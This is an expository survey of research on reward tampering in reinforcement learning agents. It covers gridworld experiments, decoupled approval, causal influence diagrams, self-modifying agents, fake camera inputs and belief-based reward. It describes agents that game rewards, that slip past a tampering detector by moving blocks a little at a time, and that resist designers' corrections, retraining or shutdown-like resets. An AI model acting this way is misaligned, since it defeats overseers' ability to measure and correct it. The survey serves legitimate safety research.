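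In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

Kumar and colleagues report how three kinds of agent behaved. The agent that learned from rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. An agent that learned to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent learned from advice about the long-run value of each action and always took the one with the highest value at that moment. It collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked up the block.

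These agents had to discover how to tamper by exploring. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to learn that moving the blocks increased their reward, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. The experiment therefore shows what agents learn when tampering is easy to discover, but not how readily they would discover it elsewhere.

### Decoupled approval

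Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a two-part remedy. First, instead of a reward, a supervisor gives each action an approval score that takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent maximises only its immediate approval, so it gains nothing by working towards a later chance to tamper. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from the supervisor's score for the other.

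The theory assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score the agent receives, whichever action it asks about. Suppose the supervisor gives an honest action a score of 1 and a tampering action a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the score the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to either answer, so the agent receives an average of 6 for honesty and 5 for tampering.

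The same cancellation works for learning by policy gradients, a method that repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters to make well-scored actions more likely. Let f(s, k) be the true approval of action k in state s, and c the amount that tampering adds. The average adjustment is

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[f(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c]\cdot\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

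The factor ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. It averages to zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The last term therefore vanishes, leaving the adjustment that the agent would make without tampering. Averaging c separately is valid only because the agent draws the two actions independently.

The actions an agent takes and the actions it asks about can become linked during training, because in periods when it often tampers, it also often asks about tampering. The Q-learning version needs a correction for this. In the small example, the agent mostly favoured the honest action in 98% of runs with the correction, in 15% without it, and in none when it asked about the actions it had taken.

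The table shows results for the apple task. An episode counts as tampering if a reading differs from the true value by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
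| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected true rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval. With policy gradients, it cut tampering from 78% to 18% of episodes, and decoupling reduced the rate further to 6%. The agent with protected rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, also tampered in 6% of episodes.

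The detector was a neural network that penalised tampering and ended the episode. It worked almost perfectly on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random worlds that satisfied their assumption about tampering. Decoupled approval succeeded in all of them, while approval without decoupling succeeded in 35%. In a second 3D task, every approval agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for ordinary rewards. But the supervisor in that task disapproved of tampering, so the result provides little evidence about decoupling.

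In both 3D tasks, the supervisor was a network already trained on the true rewards, so it could already do what the agent was learning to do. A human supervisor would need to supply that knowledge, including judgements about actions the agent never takes. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption about tampering is too strong for many real cases. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good, which would raise the score only for questions about persuasion. Decoupling does not guarantee protection against that. *MONA* later took up the other part of the design, short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval.

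### Language models with a verified record

Even decisive evidence about the reward channel helps only if the agent uses it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether three language models would use such evidence. In the game, one of two buttons gives a point, and a scorekeeper reports each result. After round 4, the buttons may swap, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither. A swap with honest reporting produces the same reports as no swap with false reporting. The models also saw one verified result from a later round, which was enough to determine whether the scorekeeper was honest.

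The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also wrongly accused an honest one in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. Its accuracy in those cases was about 35 percentage points lower when the verified result came from round 6 instead of round 5, although the round had no bearing on the answer. All three models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

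Nik Khah also asked the models which of two new buttons gave a reward, with only the scorekeeper's reports as evidence. A model that knew it was being lied to should have concluded the opposite of what the scorekeeper reported. But even when the Qwen models had correctly identified the liar, they treated its reports as true more than 80% of the time.

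## Causal diagrams and tampering with the reward function

Everitt and colleagues ask which designs give an agent a reason to tamper with its reward, whereas the researchers who ran the experiments with movable blocks counted how often particular agents tampered. They draw each design as a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, with separate symbols for the agent's decisions and its objective.

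### Three steps in a gridworld

Their running example is a grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. Over three time steps, the diagram has these arrows:

$$S_1\to S_2\to S_3,\qquad A_1\to S_2,\qquad A_2\to S_3,\qquad S_t\to R_t$$

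Here S is the state of the grid, A is the agent's action and R is the reward. In a diagram, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the objective and circles for everything else. An arrow means one thing may directly affect another. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Here they run from S₁ to A₁ and from S₂ to A₂.

The first action can affect R₂ through S₂, and R₃ through S₂ and S₃. It cannot affect R₁, because no chain of arrows leads from the action to R₁.

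An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Since influence travels only along the diagram's arrows, influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its objective. For example, an agent moving around a grid can have no instrumental goal to influence its footprints if they affect nothing else, because no path leads from them to its reward. It also can have no instrumental goal to influence the grid's walls, which affect its reward but which its actions can't change.

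If every path from X to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to make X more informative about something else. For example, an agent might wipe its camera lens to get clearer images, even though a clean lens earns no reward in itself.

### What a path does not show

An arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot show that the agent has one.

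Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the difference precisely. One of their examples is an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect the clicks directly, and they also change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks in turn. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

| Post shown | Opinions formed by | Clicks |
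|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | apolitical posts | 6 |
| Political | political posts | 9 |
| Political | apolitical posts | 5 |

The best policy is to show political posts, which get 9 clicks. The last row is hypothetical: the user sees political posts but has the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. Without the change in opinions, the political posts would get only 5 clicks, so the algorithm benefits from changing them. The paper calls this an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the objective and d an alternative decision, and let U with the subscript X_d be the objective if X behaved as it would under d while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π\*,

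$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid\text{agent's information}\,]\;\neq\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid\text{agent's information}\,]$$

If political posts got 9 clicks whatever the user's opinions, both sides would be equal and the incentive would disappear, even though the diagram would be the same.

For diagrams with a single decision, the paper proves that the path rule is as good as any rule based on the diagram alone. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision cannot affect X, and if no path leads from X to the objective, X cannot affect the objective. If a path runs from the decision through X to the objective, the agent has the incentive for some choice of numbers in the diagram. The proof lets each variable on the path copy the one before it and sets all others to 0, so the agent can reach its objective only by controlling every variable on the path. The rule does not measure how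 strong an incentive is, and using it requires already knowing the causal structure.

Designers can remove an incentive by cutting the path on either side of X. For example, they could reward the algorithm that selects posts for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts would still change the user's opinions, but those changes would no longer affect the reward.

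*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that alternates between the two cuts. A question-answering system might predict that a company will go bankrupt, and so scare off its investors and make the prediction come true. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong proposed that the designers toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the reward depends on whether it was correct. The answer to a question therefore never affects both the world and the reward.

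The 2019 paper used a broader criterion, which required only that X affect the objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), written by a group that includes two of the same researchers, pointed out that this overstates incentives. Under the broader criterion, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to bring this about. The newer criterion also requires a path from the decision to X. But the older one still shows what an agent would gain from controlling if the designer had overlooked an arrow. In one version of Super Mario, for example, certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code. A designer who didn't know this would have drawn no arrow from the moves to the program that keeps score.

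### Putting the reward function in the grid

To model tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the reward function change. Let Θ\* be the intended reward function and Θₜ the implemented one at step t. The observed and intended rewards are

$$R_t=R(S_t;\Theta_t),\qquad R^*_t=R(S_t;\Theta_*)$$

The next implemented function depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action.

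In the gridworld, the implemented reward function consists of two numbers, the value of a rock in the goal area and the value of a diamond there. Each number has its own tile, and the agent switches the number between −1 and +1 by stepping on that tile. Stepping on another tile, which represents the user, sets both numbers to their intended values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The values are reversed at the start, so the implemented function rewards rocks.

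The designers assume that the agent will neither step on the number tiles nor walk around the user. Doing either counts as tampering. Walking around the user counts because it keeps a mistaken reward function in place.

The diagram now contains a path from A₁ through Θ₂ to R₂, so a standard reward agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper. It would have no such goal if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state. In the gridworld, the agent does tamper by setting both numbers to +1, and then it collects both rocks and diamonds. From the starting values, one step on the diamond tile is enough to make this change, provided the agent stays away from the user. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

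### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, in a 2007 paper on the Gödel machine, since that program can rewrite even its own reward function. His solution was for the agent to evaluate simulated futures with the reward function it has now. At step k, the agent's objective changes as follows:

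$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent's next action can change later reward functions, but it comes too late to change Θₖ. Everitt and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimisation. It requires that the agent can query the function to find out what reward the function would give for an imagined state.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment with an earlier version of the gridworld. The agent could push a word around the grid to change which objects earned reward. The grid had more rocks than diamonds. The standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-reward-function agent left the word alone and collected diamonds, so it earned less reward but did much better at the intended task. It had learned to estimate separately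 how many rocks and diamonds it could bring to the goal area, and it maximised whichever number the current function rewarded. If it had pushed the word by accident, it would have switched to rocks.

Because its objective can change at any step, such an agent can be inconsistent over time, like the would-be bank robber in Everitt's slides. The agent might push rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after its objective changes.

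### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

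In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time, which overestimates what real agents can do. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 in every situation.

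The agents differ in the utility function they use to judge the future and in the policy they expect to follow then. In the table, the agent plays one game per step, wins 60% of its games, and gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The discount factor is 0.9. After a reset, the agent no longer cares about winning and loses every later game.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to follow | Value of not resetting | Value of resetting |
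|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility functions | its current policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will have then | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. The paper proves that this is optimal for the agent in general, because it gives a value of 1/(1−γ), the highest possible.

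The ignorant agent is indifferent because it does not foresee that the reset will change its behaviour. It values two plans equally if they differ only in their effects on the agent itself, so it may damage its own code by accident.

The realistic agent keeps its utility function. By the theorem, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose it switched to a policy that would respond badly to some percept. The agent considers every percept possible, so switching would give it lower expected utility than keeping its policy. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard had shown earlier that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas this theorem covers every optimal policy.

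The paper itself calls the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent's value function is expected utility under its original utility function. The theorem also does not rule out that the agent will fake the percepts on which its utility depends. A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the function is wrong, so it will resist designers who try to correct it. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

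The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices may fall short of the optimum by up to ε. They prove that, after t steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss of future value is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

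With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.01 at first and about 0.1 at step 23. By step 67 it reaches 10, the maximum possible value. The result grows because the agent, when it makes its plan, discounts harm at step t by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹. A plan that looks almost optimal when it is made can therefore include a modification that does great harm later. An agent that cannot modify itself avoids this because it chooses again at every step.

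Other errors do not grow in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε, the worst-case loss stays at about 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. These are all worst-case results, and the paper does not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this.

### Planning for a change of mind, or ignoring it

Everitt and colleagues apply the same distinction to current-reward-function agents. One kind foresees that its reward function may change and that its later actions will then serve the new function. This is the realistic agent under another name. Its diagram has a separate decision-maker for each step, because each step may have a different objective, and it includes the path

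$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$$

where R₃ is the reward that the first function would give. The agent may therefore want to influence its later reward function in order to control its later actions. In the gridworld, it avoids both the number tiles and the user, and gathers rocks. It never forges a reward, but avoiding the user is also tampering.

The other kind of agent ignores the problem by choosing each action as if it would control all later actions and go on pursuing its current objective. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea to design agents that people can safely interrupt. In the diagram of this agent's objective, no path leads from a later reward function to the reward, so the agent has no reason to change or protect that function. According to Everitt and colleagues, this agent gathers diamonds as intended.

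This success depends partly on the layout of the grid. The user stands directly below the agent's starting cell, and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the shortest route to the rocks and diamonds leads over the user's tile. The agent has no reason to avoid or seek the correction, so if the user stood out of the way, it would presumably keep gathering rocks.

It plans in the same way as the ignorant agent, which the 2016 paper treated as a hazard. An agent with no incentive to stop the user from correcting its reward function also has no incentive to protect that function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend planning for changes to the reward function where protection against accidents matters more, and ignoring them where the user's ability to make corrections matters more. Some existing algorithms may already do one or the other. SARSA learns from the action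 the agent actually takes next, so some versions may take changes into account. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best action will follow, so it may ignore them.

The claims about these agents rest on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to an arrow missing from the diagram:

- **Private.** The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
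- **Uninformative.** The reward function reveals nothing about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent may alter it because the user's reaction would tell it something useful.
- **State-based.** The reward for a step depends on the state at that step, not on which reward function is in place. If the current function paid a bonus whenever the diamond tile read +1, the agent would have a direct reason to step on that tile.

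The argument about the agent that plans for changes needs all three assumptions, and even then Everitt and colleagues claim only that the agent will try to preserve its reward function. The argument about the agent that ignores changes needs only the private and state-based assumptions, because that agent plans as if it would never see its later reward functions and so expects to learn nothing from them.

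### Learning a reward function the agent cannot steer

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that expect to learn more about the intended reward function but cannot influence what they should expect to learn. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable.

The direct learner maximises the intended reward and has no implemented reward function. It treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about Θ\*. No path leads from its actions to Θ\*, so it cannot change its own objective. The direct learner is the integrated Bayesian design from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report. In the gridworld, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would disregard an untrustworthy source of updates if the grid contained one.

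The three assumptions now apply to the user's data instead of the reward function. If they hold, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about what the user intends. If they fail, the agent may have other reasons. For instance, if the reward depended on the user's messages themselves, the agent might try to obtain pleasant ones. Even seeking better information can be harmful, since an agent might interrogate the user by force.

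A harder problem is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how well the user's data reflect that reward. The designers have to specify this in advance. Suppose the agent starts two-thirds confident that the user wants rocks rather than diamonds, and then the user asks for diamonds. If the designers specify that users state their wishes correctly 90% of the time, the agent's confidence in diamonds rises to 82%, and it gathers diamonds. If they specify 60%, its confidence in diamonds reaches only 43%, and it keeps gathering rocks.

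The counterfactual learner, another design from the 2018 report, avoids this difficulty. It maximises the reward function that a fixed "safe" policy would have led to. Its diagram contains two copies of the world, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy, and the agent's actions do not affect the second copy. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user updates the reward function, it can predict that this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

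The agent can observe real updates and learn to predict them, as long as updates work the same way in both copies of the world. However, it may ignore an update the user would not have made if the agent had followed the safe policy. For example, if the agent crushes something valuable and the user adds a penalty, it may disregard the penalty, because nothing would have been crushed under the safe policy.

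The table compares all five agents when the grid contains one rock and one diamond. The last column shows the intended reward per step once the agent has finished moving things.

| Agent | Possible reason to influence the reward function or its data | Assumptions | Brings to the goal area | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | to get more reward | none | rock and diamond | 0 |
| Current function, plans for changes | to preserve the function | private, uninformative, state-based | rock | −1 |
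| Current function, ignores changes | none | private, state-based | diamond | 1 |
| Direct learner | to learn more about the intended function | all three, for the data | diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual learner | to learn more about the counterfactual function | private, uninformative, state-based | diamond | 1 |

The agent that protects its reward function does worse by the intended measure than the agent that forges its own, because the protected function is wrong.

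Both learners can plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent that ignores future changes to its own learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could then replace that process with one that always returns the currently implemented reward function.

### Later work on incentives

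*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) points out that the existing criteria for incentives apply to one agent making one decision, and proposes causal games as a way to extend them. A current-reward-function agent makes several decisions, possibly with different objectives, so the proofs behind these criteria do not fully cover its diagram. This gap matters less for ruling out a goal, because an agent cannot gain anything through a variable it cannot affect, however many decisions it makes.

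*MONA* applies the criterion to one action at a time. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from its current action onwards. An agent that optimises only the immediate reward and approval for its action has a control incentive only on those two scores and the state that the action produces.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An incentive exists if controlling a variable through the decision would make optimal policies perform better or worse. Both need the same kind of path in the diagram, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the diagrams to design objectives for situations where part of the world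 is "delicate", meaning the agent should have no motive to control it.

### Deciding what counts as the reward function

All these results assume that a designer has labeled certain tiles as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process). Without the labels, the gridworld is a puzzle in which stepping on one of these tiles changes the value of a rock or a diamond, and the standard agent solves it perfectly.

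One could object that the model assumes the distinction it is supposed to explain. This seems unavoidable in the definition, since tampering is a departure from what the designer meant and someone has to specify what that was. It is a bigger problem for the remedies, because a current-reward-function agent has to query the function, so someone has to tell it where the function is. In the gridworld, this means identifying two tiles. In a real system, the function may be spread over several programs and the people who update them. Tětek and colleagues doubt that one can even define self-modification for an agent that is part of its environment, since no clear boundary separates the agent from the rest of the world.

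Even a correct label may give false reassurance. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive matters in practice only if no other variable serves as a proxy. The designers of the post-selecting algorithm wanted to reward it for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. If the prediction model were trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts had changed, the algorithm would be rewarded for choosing posts that change opinions, even though the diagram would still show no path through the user's opinions.

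*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, because it takes the causal graph as given. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes experiments to check the graph. In its example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns about this, it starts choosing left. This change in behaviour shows that the mouse is an agent and that the cheese is its objective.

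By this test, a trained network with fixed weights is generally not an agent, because it does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. The training process together with the network is an agent, because training in the changed environment would have produced different behaviour. An incentive in a diagram may therefore describe what training would favour rather than what the finished network would work out for itself.

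Experiments of this kind could show whether a system optimises its observed reward, but not which reward function the designer intended, so the designer would still have to supply that label. Protecting the labelled function also does not protect its inputs. An agent can leave the scoring program alone and still hold a picture in front of the camera that supplies the program's data.

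## Tampering with what the reward function observes

An unedited reward function can still give reward for nothing if its inputs are false. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The function still rewards only arrival, but the car now gets that reward without driving there.

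### Fake diamonds on the lens

Their gridworld has a version of this problem. The agent and the reward function share one camera, which shows only four cells above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four cells in view, and another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to the camera lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all.

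The most rewarding plan is to step on the diamond tile until fake diamonds fill the view, then go to the goal area. If all four visible cells lie in the goal area, the reward function counts four diamonds, even if the only real diamond has not moved.

Let Θᴼ describe how the camera image relates to the things that matter for the task. The image and the reward are then

$$O_t=O(S_t;\Theta^O_t),\qquad R_t=R(O_t;\Theta^R)$$

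and the agent's incentive runs along the path

$$A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$$

This path bypasses the reward function Θᴿ, so protecting that function does not block it. A current-reward-function agent judges imagined futures by its present function, but it applies that function to the images it expects to receive, including the fake diamonds. One could similarly try to hold the lens fixed by scoring each imagined future on the image a clean lens would show. This is harder because the reward function is a program the agent can run on any input, while computing the clean image requires a state of the world as input.

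By the paper's definition, an agent tampers with the input if it changes this relation beyond the range its designers intended. An agent that turns its head also changes the image, but within that range. The definition refers only to features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. If it referred to the whole state of the world, holding a picture in front of the camera would not count as tampering, because the camera would still be showing what was in front of it. As with the reward function, the designers have to say what counts as tampering.

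Because the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to leave the lens alone. Once fake diamonds fill its view, it has to find the goal area from memory. The diagram shows this reason as a second path, from the image through the agent's next action to later reward. Losing its view matters little in a small grid, where the agent can plan its route beforehand, but it would matter more in a changing environment. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and keep its own view clear, so Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper.

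### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard starts with an everyday example. He can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as they are represented in his mental model of the world, and he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong. A film gives him false observations, but they only update his model of a make-believe world.

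His proposal, the model-based utility function, has two steps. The agent first finds the single program that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce this history, and ρ(q) is a prior that favours short programs. The program can involve chance and has internal states that the agent does not observe. In the second step, the agent computes utility from those states:

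$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\;u_\lambda(h,z)$$

where z is a possible history of the program's internal states. The observations still matter, but only as evidence about z.

In Hibbard's main example, the world consists of three on/off variables:

$$s_t=r_{t-1}\ \text{xor}\ v_{t-1}\ \text{(with probability 0.99)},\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

The "xor" of two variables is on if exactly one of them is on. In the remaining 1% of cases, s takes the opposite value. The agent normally sees s and v, but never r. It also has a switch, b, that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses, which makes b a delusion box. At each step the agent guesses the value of the hidden variable, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if wrong.

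The designer cannot refer to r by name, because the agent has yet to learn that r exists. The utility function therefore contains a description, "the environment variable that is not observed", and after a training period the agent looks for a variable in its model that matches. The readings usually repeat a cycle of seven steps, which is too long for two on/off variables to track. If the agent forges its readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached without the forgery. The position in the cycle must therefore be stored somewhere other than the readings. Hibbard checked 1,458 simple candidate models by computer, and only the correct rule reproduced the cycle.

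Hibbard then proves that the agent leaves the switch off. Forged readings don't change r, and the agent's model includes what the switch does, so they don't change its beliefs about r either. They only hide evidence. An agent with honest readings always knows r, because r is the previous value of s. If it turns the switch on and leaves it on, the 1% errors accumulate and its guesses get worse:

| Values of s missed in a row | Chance of guessing r correctly |
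|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 350 | 51% |

This loss of information is the agent's only reason not to forge readings, and it can be a weak one. One forged reading lowers the agent's utility by only 0.01. If s always followed its rule, the agent could predict r forever and, as Hibbard acknowledges, would be indifferent to the switch, though it would still have no reason to turn it on.

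In his second example, the agent observes the variable it cares about. This variable, s, takes a new random value every four steps and stays the same in between. The agent has to predict it one step ahead, so it is certain to be right three times out of four and has an even chance the fourth time. Its average utility is 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it always forges its reading. (It could forge the other three readings at no cost, as long as it looked once after each change.)

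Whether the agent in this example uses the delusion box also depends on what the description in its utility function matches. "The environment variable that is observed" is meant to match s. If it matched the agent's reading of s instead, the agent could set each reading to agree with its last prediction and get a utility of 1 at every step. It would then use the delusion box, even though the world and the agent's model of it would be the same.

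Hibbard accepts that the descriptions may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. He claims only that the approach should work where designers know something about the environment, as they do in the physical world. He supports this with examples rather than a theorem about a broad class of agents. He considers a model-based utility function impossible when nothing is known about the environment. A universal agent such as AIXI starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment, although its designers know more.

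### Belief-based reward

Everitt and colleagues restate Hibbard's idea in terms of belief states. A belief state summarizes everything in the agent's history that helps it predict future observations. It may be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward function takes the belief state as its input instead of the camera image.

This makes the predictive model that produces the belief states a new target for tampering. Suppose the reward function bases the agent's reward on the first number in its belief state, which stands for the probability that the diamond is in the goal area. An agent that is 90% confident the diamond is there has the belief state (0.9, 0.1). After an update, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The unchanged reward function would now reward the agent for keeping the diamond out of the goal area.

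The consequences depend on whether the agent plans for such changes, just as they do when the reward function changes. Claim 8 in the paper concerns an agent that does. It may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, because a different model would lead its later self to act differently:

$$A_1\to\Theta^{PM}_2\to A_2\to B_3\to R_3$$

Θᴾᴹ is the predictive model, and the first model supplies the belief B₃ that determines the reward. Such an agent might resist further training that would make its model more accurate, or it could accept the training and adjust its reward function to the new representation.

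According to Claim 9, an agent that chooses each action as if its present model would guide all later actions has no instrumental goal to influence its later models. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, in the same sense as the reward function in the earlier claims. The agent in Claim 9 must also assume that its later selves will learn nothing about the world from the fact that their model has changed.

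A designer can drop the requirement of a fixed reward function by combining this agent with current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, the combined agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(B^k_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

where the model of step k produces the beliefs and the reward function of step k scores them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, neither kind of reward tampering is an instrumental goal for this agent.

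Claim 9 is only that the agent will not tamper with its model. Two more things must be true for belief-based reward to produce the intended behaviour.

First, the belief state has to contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict images encourages it to track the real diamond only if some future image might show it. This condition holds in the gridworld because the lens is clean at the start and the agent can clear it again by adding a fifth picture. If the fakes were permanent, the model could predict every later image without representing the diamond. The reward function can help by rewarding the agent only when the evidence is clear, which gives the agent a reason to produce clear evidence.

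Second, the reward function has to read the belief state correctly. If it misreads some belief states, the agent may seek those out, as it would exploit any other badly specified reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the relation between states and beliefs is stable because the agent doesn't tamper with its model, so the beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle". But someone still has to interpret them, and that is hard when the model is a large neural network.

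In his 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard plays down the related worry that the model may be inaccurate. He writes that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious failures, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts everything well but stores its beliefs in a form that the reward function misreads.

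Even an agent with an accurate and readable model may change the people whose judgement defines its goal. If its utility depends on how satisfied people are, it may make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. The agent would then gain nothing by changing the values of the people who live with an outcome, provided it cannot influence the values used to judge that outcome.

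### Rewards that depend on the whole history

A reward function could also take the full record of the agent's actions and observations as input. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) called an agent that maximises a function of this record an "observation-utility maximiser", and argued that reinforcement learning agents would often pursue goals that conflict with people's.

The record helps because it includes the agent's actions. In the gridworld, four fake diamonds look the same as four real ones, but the record shows that the agent stepped on the diamond tile four times. Everitt and colleagues use this idea to argue that a suitable reward function exists. Suppose some deterministic policy, one that involves no chance, reliably does the task. The record shows whether the agent has followed this policy so far, so a reward function can give reward only as long as it has. An agent that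 maximises this reward does the task and doesn't tamper with its inputs. In the gridworld, the function would give reward only if the agent moved up once, moved right once to push the diamond into the goal area, and then stopped.

But to write this function, the designers would already need the policy, and they could simply program the agent to follow it. They want a function that recognises a completed task, so that the agent can find a good way to complete it. Such a function runs into the original difficulty of inferring whether the task is complete from images that may have been falsified.

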